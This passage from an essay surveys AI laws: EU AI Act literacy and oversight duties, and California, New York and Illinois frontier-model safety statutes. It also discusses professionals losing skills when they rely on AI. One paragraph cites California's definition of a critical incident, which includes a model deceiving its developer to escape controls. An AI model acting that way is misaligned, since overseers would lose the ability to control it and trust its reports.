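The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring knowledge. Its provision on AI literacy, which took effect in February 2025, originally required companies and public bodies to take steps to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that governments and the Commission be required to encourage such training instead. The Act defines literacy as the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise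 its risks. Under this definition, a hospital could provide a good course on the AI scribe's errors while its trainees forgot how to write a note.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system at work, but workers don't get a vote on its use. These rules are useful from an organological perspective, but they don't require anyone to test whether overseers remain competent after years in the role. An AI scribe that only drafts notes would usually fall outside the high-risk category. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

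The Act helps shared sources a little. Companies that develop general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training material and have a policy for complying with copyright law. These rules may help authors claim payment, but they don't create a fund for Wikipedia or future sites like Stack Overflow.

American state laws deal mainly with the dangers that the agent view describes. The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) summarises three of these laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July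 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

California's definition of a critical incident includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Organologists have proposed nothing comparable. But the definition is narrow, and the Australian Medicare incident would probably not have met it, because nobody was hurt and neither side reported that the model had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. These laws regulate the companies that develop the largest models, so they don't govern how a hospital trains its doctors.

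None of these laws, European or American, requires anyone to measure what people can do without AI, how varied a profession's work remains, or whether the public sources that models learn from are still growing. Measuring what people can do without AI may be a job for the bodies that license professions. American pilots who want to carry passengers must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013 the US aviation regulator also urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it had found an increase in manual handling errors. The organisations that accredit medical training could similarly require trainees to write a certain number of notes unaided each year. Many trainees already log the procedures they perform, so the rule would be easy to administer, but nobody yet knows how many notes would be enough.
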